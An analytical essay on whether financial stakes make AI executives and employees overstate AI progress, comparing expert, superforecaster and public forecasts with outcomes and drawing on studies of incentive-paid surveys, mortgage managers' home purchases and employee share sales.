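On at least one question, the public was less cautious than experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel predicted when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median dates of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. The public, which had the weakest ties to the industry, came closest to the optimism of Sam Altman, who had been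 predicting that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon".

### Employees and chief executives

The heads of AI companies were much more optimistic than the panel. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He later suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow 2% by 2030.

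To measure expectations of very fast progress, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that, at the end of 2030, 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI, and 28% would say the slow one did. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but corrected this after readers objected.

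The correction matters because a share of votes is different from a probability. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 40% chance of progress so fast that half the panel chooses the rapid scenario, and otherwise expect almost nobody to choose it, which would give an answer of about 20%. Critics therefore can't subtract the 23% from Amodei's 50% or 90% to measure how far the forecasts differ.

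The contrast between leaders and panel members is still large, and if it comes from money, employees with valuable stock should share some of their leaders' optimism. LEAP found no clear sign of this, although it had few such employees. Chief executives hold far more stock than most of their staff, but they also speak in public for companies that need investors, while panel members answer a survey that rewards accuracy. Journalists and researchers also tend to quote the boldest predictions, which makes company leaders look more extreme. If chief executives answered LEAP's questions under the same scoring rules, neither the demands of public speaking nor selective quotation would affect the comparison.

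### Forecasts of economic growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked in more detail how AI would affect the American economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants an average of eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), both overall and assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030.

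| Group | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Around 2030, if AI progress is rapid | Around 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts for 2030 are almost identical. The groups disagree more about 2050, especially if AI progress is rapid. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows by 5.3% doubles in a little over 13.

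Kunda's account of motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, because evidence constrains forecasts for 2050 much less than those for 2030. But people with different theories would also disagree more about a distant and unfamiliar future. In some economic models, AI that can do research speeds up growth, which pays for more AI and research. Someone who accepts such a model will expect much faster growth than someone who thinks new technologies usually take decades to spread.

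In the rapid scenario for 2050, the lowest quarter of economists forecast growth of 3.0% or less, and the lowest quarter of the industry and policy group forecast 3.1% or less. The top quarter of economists forecast 4.5% or more, compared with 10% or more for the top quarter of the industry and policy group. Many people in the industry and policy group therefore gave forecasts similar to the economists', and a minority with very high forecasts accounts for much of the gap between the groups. A stake that affected everyone in the industry to a similar degree would have raised the lower forecasts too.

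Karger and colleagues pooled industry staff with policy specialists in most of their analyses, including the growth forecasts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from people who work for AI companies. If industry staff gave higher forecasts than economists, but policy specialists did not, the pooled average would understate the difference between industry staff and economists by almost half. The two kinds of expert do seem to think differently in some respects, since policy specialists mentioned an investment bubble in their written explanations more often than any other group did.

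Industry staff were again hard to recruit. Karger and colleagues sent them roughly 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. The results from these few volunteers may not represent the industry.

A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP members answered in February 2026, reported computer scientists' forecasts separately. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, their median forecast was growth of 5.5% a year, compared with 6.0% for the industry and policy group and 4.0% for economists. For 2030 in the same scenario, the computer scientists' forecast was the highest at 5.0%, compared with 4.0% for industry and policy and 3.0% for economists. More than half of LEAP's original computer scientists were professors. Some of them may profit from AI, but they have a weaker financial tie to it than AI company employees do. The main divide therefore seems to be between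 economists and people who work on AI, wherever they are employed.

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement within each group was larger than disagreement between groups. Among economists, different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for about 50 times as much of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030 as different views of how fast AI would advance. If that is true more widely, two people who expect AI to advance equally fast may describe its economic future very differently, and a critic who attributes the difference to one person's interest in hyping the technology will have misidentified what they disagree about.

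The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and this probably made the groups' forecasts more similar, because people may have kept their forecasts close to those figures. An employee who expected growth of 20% a year might have hesitated to write that beside a chart showing decades of growth below 5%. The authors also acknowledged that their sample may have left out the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

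### Leaders with similar stakes and different dates

If money largely determined what AI leaders say, people with similar stakes should say similar things. The heads of the leading companies all expect powerful AI fairly soon, but their dates differ. In January 2025 Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said something he could reasonably call AGI might arrive in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that". Amodei's prediction of 2026 or 2027 was several years before the start of that range.

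Part of the difference may come from definitions. Hassabis was describing a system with all human cognitive abilities, while Amodei was describing systems better than almost all people at almost all things, which could still lack a few abilities.

Amodei and Hassabis also have different financial stakes. Anthropic was raising money from outside investors throughout this period, while Google could pay for DeepMind out of its advertising revenue. Amodei may therefore have had more need to sound optimistic, but a critic who argues this is fitting the explanation to dates that are already known. If Hassabis had given the earlier date, the same critic might have pointed out that Google's share price depends on AI too. Two or three famous examples are too few to settle the question. A proper test would rank many company leaders by how much they depend on new investment, then check whether those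 who depend on it most gave the earliest dates.

LeCun expects human-level AI to take much longer. His company gains if investors believe that the weaknesses he sees in today's models are serious but can be overcome. A financial stake in AI can therefore favour long timelines as well as short ones, depending on what the person is selling.

### How forecasts and attitudes changed in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, which asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale, 8 meant a change comparable to electricity, and the maximum, 10, meant one comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers of people who took both surveys.

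| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. If the experts' earlier optimism had come only from wishful thinking, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, should not have moved towards it as new evidence arrived. The change fits better with the experts having been better informed. However, most of these experts did not work at AI companies. They also raised their own forecasts, so the gap narrowed only because the superforecasters raised theirs by more.

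On some questions the superforecasters had become more optimistic than the experts. The institute asked when AI would be able to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it would not happen this century moves the date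 by which they thought it more likely than not to later, probably the second half of the 2050s. These dates are much later than Amodei's, although the definition is more demanding than many that company leaders use.

The same survey asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, a question about attitudes as much as technology.

| View of AI's effects | Experts | Superforecasters | General public |
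|---|---|---|---|
| The overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy and not for any connection with AI, were the most favourable group overall. There were only about 60 of them, so their 69.8% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Their lead over the experts could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the public is too large for that. They also expected AI to change society slightly less than the experts did.

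Experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on problem-solving, but the two groups gave nearly the same answer about relationships. If experts simply wanted to think well of AI, they should have been more hopeful about relationships too. Many of them have probably seen AI help solve problems in their own work, which may explain the difference.

The public's lower opinion of AI may reflect people's stake in their own jobs, which could also lead them to doubt that AI works. A survey that found investors or executives keener on AI than the public would also be hard to interpret, because investors own more shares but also tend to be richer and less likely to lose a job, and they may use AI more. People asked whether AI will do good may also answer honestly about whether it will do good for people like them, so an investor and an office worker could disagree without either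 misjudging the technology.

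## Whether optimistic predictions proved too optimistic

Surveys can show whether people with a stake in AI expect more progress than other people do, but finding out whether they expect too much requires comparing their forecasts with what later happened. If a stake inflates forecasts, people who have one should tend to predict more progress than occurs, and to overestimate it by more than people without a stake who answered the same questions at the same time.

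This is a test for directional error, a tendency to miss on one side instead of at random. When the forecast is a date, the error is

error = actual year − forecast year

so a positive error means that the forecast was too early. People who make forecasts at the same time face the same surprises, such as a new method that works better than the evidence suggested. A group's average error therefore has two parts:

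average error = shared surprise + the group's own bias

Suppose the evidence in 2025 suggested that some AI milestone would arrive in 2036, but it arrives in 2030. An unbiased outsider would have predicted 2036, six years too late. A shareholder whose hopes brought the forecast forward by five years would have predicted 2031, only one year too late. The shareholder's forecast was more accurate, but subtracting one error from the other still reveals the five years of bias, because the milestone's unexpectedly early arrival affects both errors equally.

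A track record can therefore show that a group's forecasts lean one way, but not why. A biased person may be right by luck, and the five years could also come from a selection effect or an information advantage. Inside information should improve forecasts whether progress turns out faster or slower than expected, while wishful thinking improves them only when progress is faster. To distinguish the two, researchers need some questions where progress was faster than expected and some where it was slower.

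### A tournament that underestimated AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included such questions. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

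| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The probabilities in each column add up to the number of these results that the group expected, about 1.0 for the experts and 0.4 for the superforecasters. All four happened, so both groups were much too pessimistic. However, the four results are not independent, because improvements in the same language models contributed to all of them.

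Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, then, the experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology, as we would expect if people tend to be optimistic about their own field, whether because of motivated reasoning or a selection effect. The AI experts' better record is therefore weaker evidence of special knowledge. But there were only two climate questions, and the institute grouped people by expertise, not by how much money they had at stake.

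Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Members of both groups typically failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Success at predicting next year's benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to whose predictions for the distant future to trust.

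### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The forecasters in the AI Digest's 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would advance. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, analysed the answers of 421 people. Almost three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

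They made their forecasts around the start of 2025 and predicted where things would stand at the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
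| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified, and the largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. If anything, the group slightly underestimated AI's abilities, though critics would expect it to overestimate them.

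The FrontierMath forecast was accurate overall, but predictions rose during the survey after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median prediction was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The later group seems to have overreacted to the news, much as owners did in the experiments by Hartzmark and colleagues.

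Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' combined annualised revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculated that even with the right figure, the growth rates many people assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

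Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds the results of some of its own staff, including people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Thomas Larsen came 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. They work for a nonprofit, so shares in their employer can't have caused the error.

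### Dated predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies rarely take part in such surveys, so the evidence about their forecasts comes mostly from interviews. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. His deadlines were therefore September 2025 for 90% and March 2026 for nearly all code.

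Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's. The prediction is easier to meet for Anthropic's own code, because the company makes one of the leading coding tools and its engineers have good reason to use it. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new production code, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. The share was over 90% in September 2026, according to a report on the company's stock-market filing by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*.

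Even by the easier standard, the prediction came true about a year late, probably after 15 to 18 months instead of three to six. The prediction about "essentially all" code also failed at Anthropic, although Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

In the February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, reposted as *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of that size matters little in a ten-year forecast, but it is at least twice as long as the whole period covered by his forecast about code.

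Nobody without a stake seems to have made a forecast on the same measure, so we can't calculate how much of the error was particular to Amodei. The closest comparison is a late 2025 survey in which LEAP's members predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One commenter noted that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score could change a lot by chance. Still, the experts expected this score about five years too late, whereas Amodei's forecast, which was about the use of AI in programming, was a year too early.

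Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made a bolder prediction on 8 April 2024. He told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). *AI will be ‘smarter than the smartest human’ within next two years* (InDaily Queensland, 2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the prediction also depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand.

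Musk's prediction failed on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, which include adding page numbers to a document. But the prediction had no agreed test, so Musk could reply that AI had already surpassed most people at competition mathematics. Its condition was also open-ended, so he could argue that electricity was in short supply.

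Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* that in January 2025 he did not believe any laboratory would reach AGI that year, and that he criticised people who hype the technology for business reasons. By most definitions of AGI, his forecast was right. A fair score has to include forecasts that something won't happen, even though few people remember them.

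Other predictions are still open:

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI's capabilities will probably exceed those of all humans "within the next five years" | April 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models will be "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields in two to four years, with 70–80% confidence | March 2029 |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | 2030 |
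| Hassabis, September 2025 | Drug discovery could take months instead of years "in the next couple of years" | About September 2027 |

The unemployment forecast will be hard to judge even in 2030. Amodei said that this could happen, so low unemployment would not strictly prove him wrong, and a recession could raise unemployment even if AI had no effect. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), his host recalled a related warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Researchers could check that more directly by counting the jobs, if they first agreed on which ones were entry-level.

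Hassabis told Bloomberg in *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) that he would "like to see" faster drug discovery and thought it possible, which is closer to an ambition than a forecast. Some predictions have no deadline. In November 2026, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration of progress "imminent", which nobody can score until the company gives a time frame.

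### Odds on a famous problem in mathematics

Mathematics allows a better comparison, because a company leader and a panel of experts made predictions about nearly the same event. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That January, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" another, and might do so in "a year or year and a half". Journalists later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In June, however, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems.

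LEAP asked about the problems in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A stricter Metaculus question (2024) required an AI system to solve a problem independently and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

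On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Hassabis had named the wrong company, and the solution came two months after his deadline. But his forecast of what AI would be able to do was very accurate, and much closer than the Clay president's.

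The experts' odds look worse than they were because LEAP's question counts a solution only once the Clay Institute has accepted it. The institute requires at least two years to pass after publication, so the earliest possible date is now late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

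Mayland said that Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast the most, and that he had to judge whether Hassabis was a "serious person". He suspected that other panel members had given the statement too little weight. Anyone who dismissed it because Hassabis had a stake in AI would have ignored some of the best evidence available.

The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues reported that in mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. Those forecasts did not cover the much harder Tier 4, on which AI then scored below 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A system that can do this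 should easily pass 75% on the easier tiers, years before the experts expected.

On the Millennium question, industry staff gave roughly the same odds as economists, policy specialists and academic computer scientists, and all of these groups were too pessimistic. In the earlier formula, the shared surprise was large and the difference in bias was too small to notice. If their financial stake had made industry staff more optimistic, their odds would have been closer to the truth than the other groups' odds.

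### Capability and economic effect

A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about how much it will change the economy. Epoch AI quotes Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as those with long timelines predict.

Recent forecasts of revenue, the measure that matters most to shareholders, have however been too low. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion it earned in the same period a year before. The previous year, even the AI Digest's optimistic forecasters had predicted only about half of the industry leaders' actual revenue.

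But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. A company can buy AI for all its employees and find that they produce little more than before. The boldest claims about growth and jobs are about what happens after companies buy AI, and most of their deadlines have not arrived.

Driverless cars will provide an earlier test. At the end of 2024, they made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, and so predicted 2.2%. He argued that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another. If he is right, the experts will have been too optimistic about driverless cars, even though they were too pessimistic about mathematics.

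The tournament's climate forecasts failed in a similar way, since carbon capture and clean hydrogen also depend on building expensive equipment. Leaders who extrapolate from benchmark scores to the whole economy may make this mistake even if owning shares doesn't bias them.

### What a fair sample would need

Because people tend to quote the boldest predictions, a group of leaders can look biased when it is not. Suppose 20 leaders each predict the date of some milestone, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest of the 20 dates will be about 5.6 years too early. If journalists quote only that one, readers will conclude that AI leaders are far too optimistic, even though the predictions are right on average.

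Speakers also choose which of their past predictions to mention. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both had happened by 2024. But he cited these predictions after they had come true, so a listener can't tell how many others he has forgotten.

The result also depends on when the predictions are assessed. At the end of 2026, a prediction of AGI by 2025 has already failed, but it is too early to show that a prediction of AGI by 2047 was too optimistic. A critic who scores only predictions about AGI will therefore find that the optimists were wrong, while one who looks only at milestones AI has already reached, such as the olympiad gold medal, will find many people who expected them too late. To avoid both problems, researchers have to choose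 the questions before they know the answers, as they did for the tournament and LEAP.

Forecasters need to be asked the same question, because wording can change their answers considerably. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked half of the participants for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. Participants put even odds 17 years away when asked the first question, and 34 years away when asked the second. If a chief executive names a year and a sceptic gives a probability, the wording alone could produce a gap as large as the one that critics attribute to money.

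The same survey suggests that researchers' forecasts can be too late as well as too early. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, and expected dates became earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. This suggests that the 2022 forecasts were too late. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that a 2016 survey had also covered, the dates were later than researchers had given then, so the 2016 researchers may have been too optimistic about those tasks.

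To study company leaders properly, researchers would start with a list of speakers, including cautious ones, and collect every dated prediction they made over a fixed period. They would record how much each speaker stood to gain and ask the same questions of people with similar knowledge but no stake. Judges would then decide whether each prediction had come true without knowing who made it, because a judge who dislikes Musk may read his words more strictly than Hassabis's.

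Such a study would need a large sample. If individual errors had a standard deviation of three years, researchers would need about 140 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of one year. Leading AI companies have only a few chief executives between them, and these executives often repeat the same prediction in several interviews, so researchers would also have to include senior employees and the heads of smaller companies.

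## Telling sincere belief from sales talk

Musk wrongly predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any person around the end of 2025, but his error doesn't show whether he believed the prediction, because a sincere forecaster can be as wrong as a dishonest one. Researchers try to tell the two apart by looking for situations where exaggerating costs the speaker money or where the speaker has nobody to impress.

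### Paying for correct answers

In an ordinary survey, people lose nothing by giving a false answer. If two groups disagree, and the gap between them shrinks when researchers pay for correct answers, some people had probably been saying things they did not believe. Payment should shrink the gap much less if it comes from motivated reasoning, just as larger bonuses did not reduce the bias in Mayraz's wheat experiment.

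In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) used this method to study why Democrats and Republicans expect such different rates of inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and about 1,000 in March 2025, under a Republican one. Roughly half of the first group took part again. All participants received a second payment a year later. Some got a fixed $4, while others could earn up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecasts had been.

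| Average forecast of inflation over the next year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, first forecast unpaid | 2.1% | 7.3% | 5.1 |
| September 2024, paid for accuracy | 0.2% | 2.4% | 2.2 |
| March 2025, first forecast unpaid | 14.9% | −1.6% | 16.5 |
| March 2025, paid for accuracy | 6.3% | −0.6% | 6.9 |

Without payment, each party's supporters expected much higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Payment cut the gap between the averages by more than half. Because a few extreme answers can distort an average, Rholes and Wabitsch also calculated how far one party's answers would have to move to match the full distribution of the other's. By that measure, payment removed 75% of the gap in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They concluded that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning statements people make because they lose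 nothing by making them.

The rest of the gap could come from the parties following different news or interpreting the same news differently. To find out which, the researchers showed everyone the Federal Reserve's latest inflation forecast and asked for a new prediction. When people were paid for accuracy, Democrats and Republicans gave the forecast about the same weight overall. But supporters of the president's party gave it more weight than their opponents, mainly among people who were not optimistic about the economy. Different news habits alone would not explain this, and Rholes and Wabitsch consider it consistent with motivated reasoning.

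The estimate of cheap talk may be too high, because some of the unpaid answers were probably careless rather than insincere. Payment also makes people think harder. Participants were 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number when their first forecast could earn money. In 2024, payment reduced the average forecast among independents, who had no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%.

Researchers could apply the method to AI by asking employees of AI companies and outsiders the same questions and paying a random half of each group for accuracy. LEAP has published comparisons between professions but not between paid and unpaid answers, so its results do not show how much more optimistic industry staff would have sounded without its rewards for accuracy.

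Germany's central bank registered an experiment on attitudes to AI in 2024. In *Beliefs about AI and Financial Markets*, Beutel and Stockerl (2024) planned to survey about 9,000 firms and 4,000 households. They would tell some about the likely benefits of AI and others about its risks, then ask about economic growth and share prices. This can show how information changes people's answers, but not whether those answers are sincere.

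Paying people for accurate forecasts works best when researchers can check the forecasts soon, since few people will think harder today for $10 they would receive in 2040. The payment also has to be worth more than what people gain by exaggerating. A few dollars may outweigh the satisfaction of supporting one's party in a survey, but not the billions that a chief executive might raise with a bold public forecast.

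### How mortgage managers bought their own homes

People's personal investments can involve much larger sums. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices collapsed, many people concluded that the sellers had known prices would fall. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by examining what people in the business had done with their own homes.

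They selected 400 managers, mostly from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. The managers were mid-level staff, such as vice presidents and traders, whose work included pricing mortgage securities. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, and the lawyers were of similar age and location. They used public records to find which homes everyone had bought and sold.

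If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more. They did neither.

| Transactions in 2005, per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjusting for age and for how many people already had more than one home, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers bought significantly more than the analysts. The managers also bought more than the lawyers, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell most, than around New York.

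Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' buying and selling left them 3.8 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with. If they recognised the bubble and planned to sell at the top, they failed to do it. The analysts and the lawyers each lost about 2 points in this way. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them, although critics mostly suspected the selling firms.

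A manager could earn a bonus by selling bad securities and leave the buyers with the loss, but earned no bonus for buying an overpriced second home. Their home purchases therefore suggest that these managers sincerely expected house prices to hold up. Their jobs may still have distorted that expectation, but even someone who reasoned well from the available information might have missed the crash. Cheng and colleagues note that their tests cannot identify why the managers failed to see it coming.

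In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their homes than the managers did. This suggests that some people who knew the housing market well, but did not depend on mortgage securities for their living, were more careful or luckier than the managers.

The study does not rule out all deceit by the managers. They were not the kind of borrowers whose risky loans went into the worst securities, so their own homes are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans. Emails from later lawsuits show people in the business calling mortgage securities garbage. A banker could have thought a particular product was garbage and still expected house prices to rise. Similarly, an AI company's founder could exaggerate what a product does today while sincerely expecting AGI within five years.

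### When AI employees sell their shares

Nobody seems to have made a comparable study of AI employees' finances. The best-known evidence about what they do with their own money is their sales of company shares. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares in a sale completed in August 2026, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*. That sale and two earlier ones totaled more than $15 billion. A critic might ask why people who expect AI to transform the economy would sell.

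One answer is that they have too much of their wealth in one place. The economist Robert Merton derived a rule for how much of a person's wealth to keep in a risky investment:

share of wealth = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is what the person expects to earn each year beyond the return on a safe investment. Variance measures how much the return fluctuates, and risk aversion measures how much the person dislikes those fluctuations. The table assumes a risk aversion of 3 and a variance of 0.36, meaning a typical year's return differs from the average by about 60 percentage points.

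| Extra return the employee expects each year | Share of wealth to keep in the company |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 40% | 37% |

Under the rule, even an employee who expects the shares to beat a safe investment by 40 percentage points a year should keep only 37% of their wealth in them. If this employee owns nothing else, they should sell almost two-thirds of the shares. Employees can therefore sell much of their stake and still be very optimistic about it. Wilson quoted a description of these company-organised sales as "just a release valve for liquidity", meaning a way for staff to turn paper wealth into cash.

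Keeping shares is also an ambiguous sign of belief, because employees may be unable to sell, may want to delay a tax bill, or may feel that selling is disloyal. Cheng and colleagues studied homes instead of company shares partly because loyalty affects how people trade company shares. The timing of a sale can mislead too. OpenAI planned the August sale in March, so its date does not suggest that employees had just received bad news.

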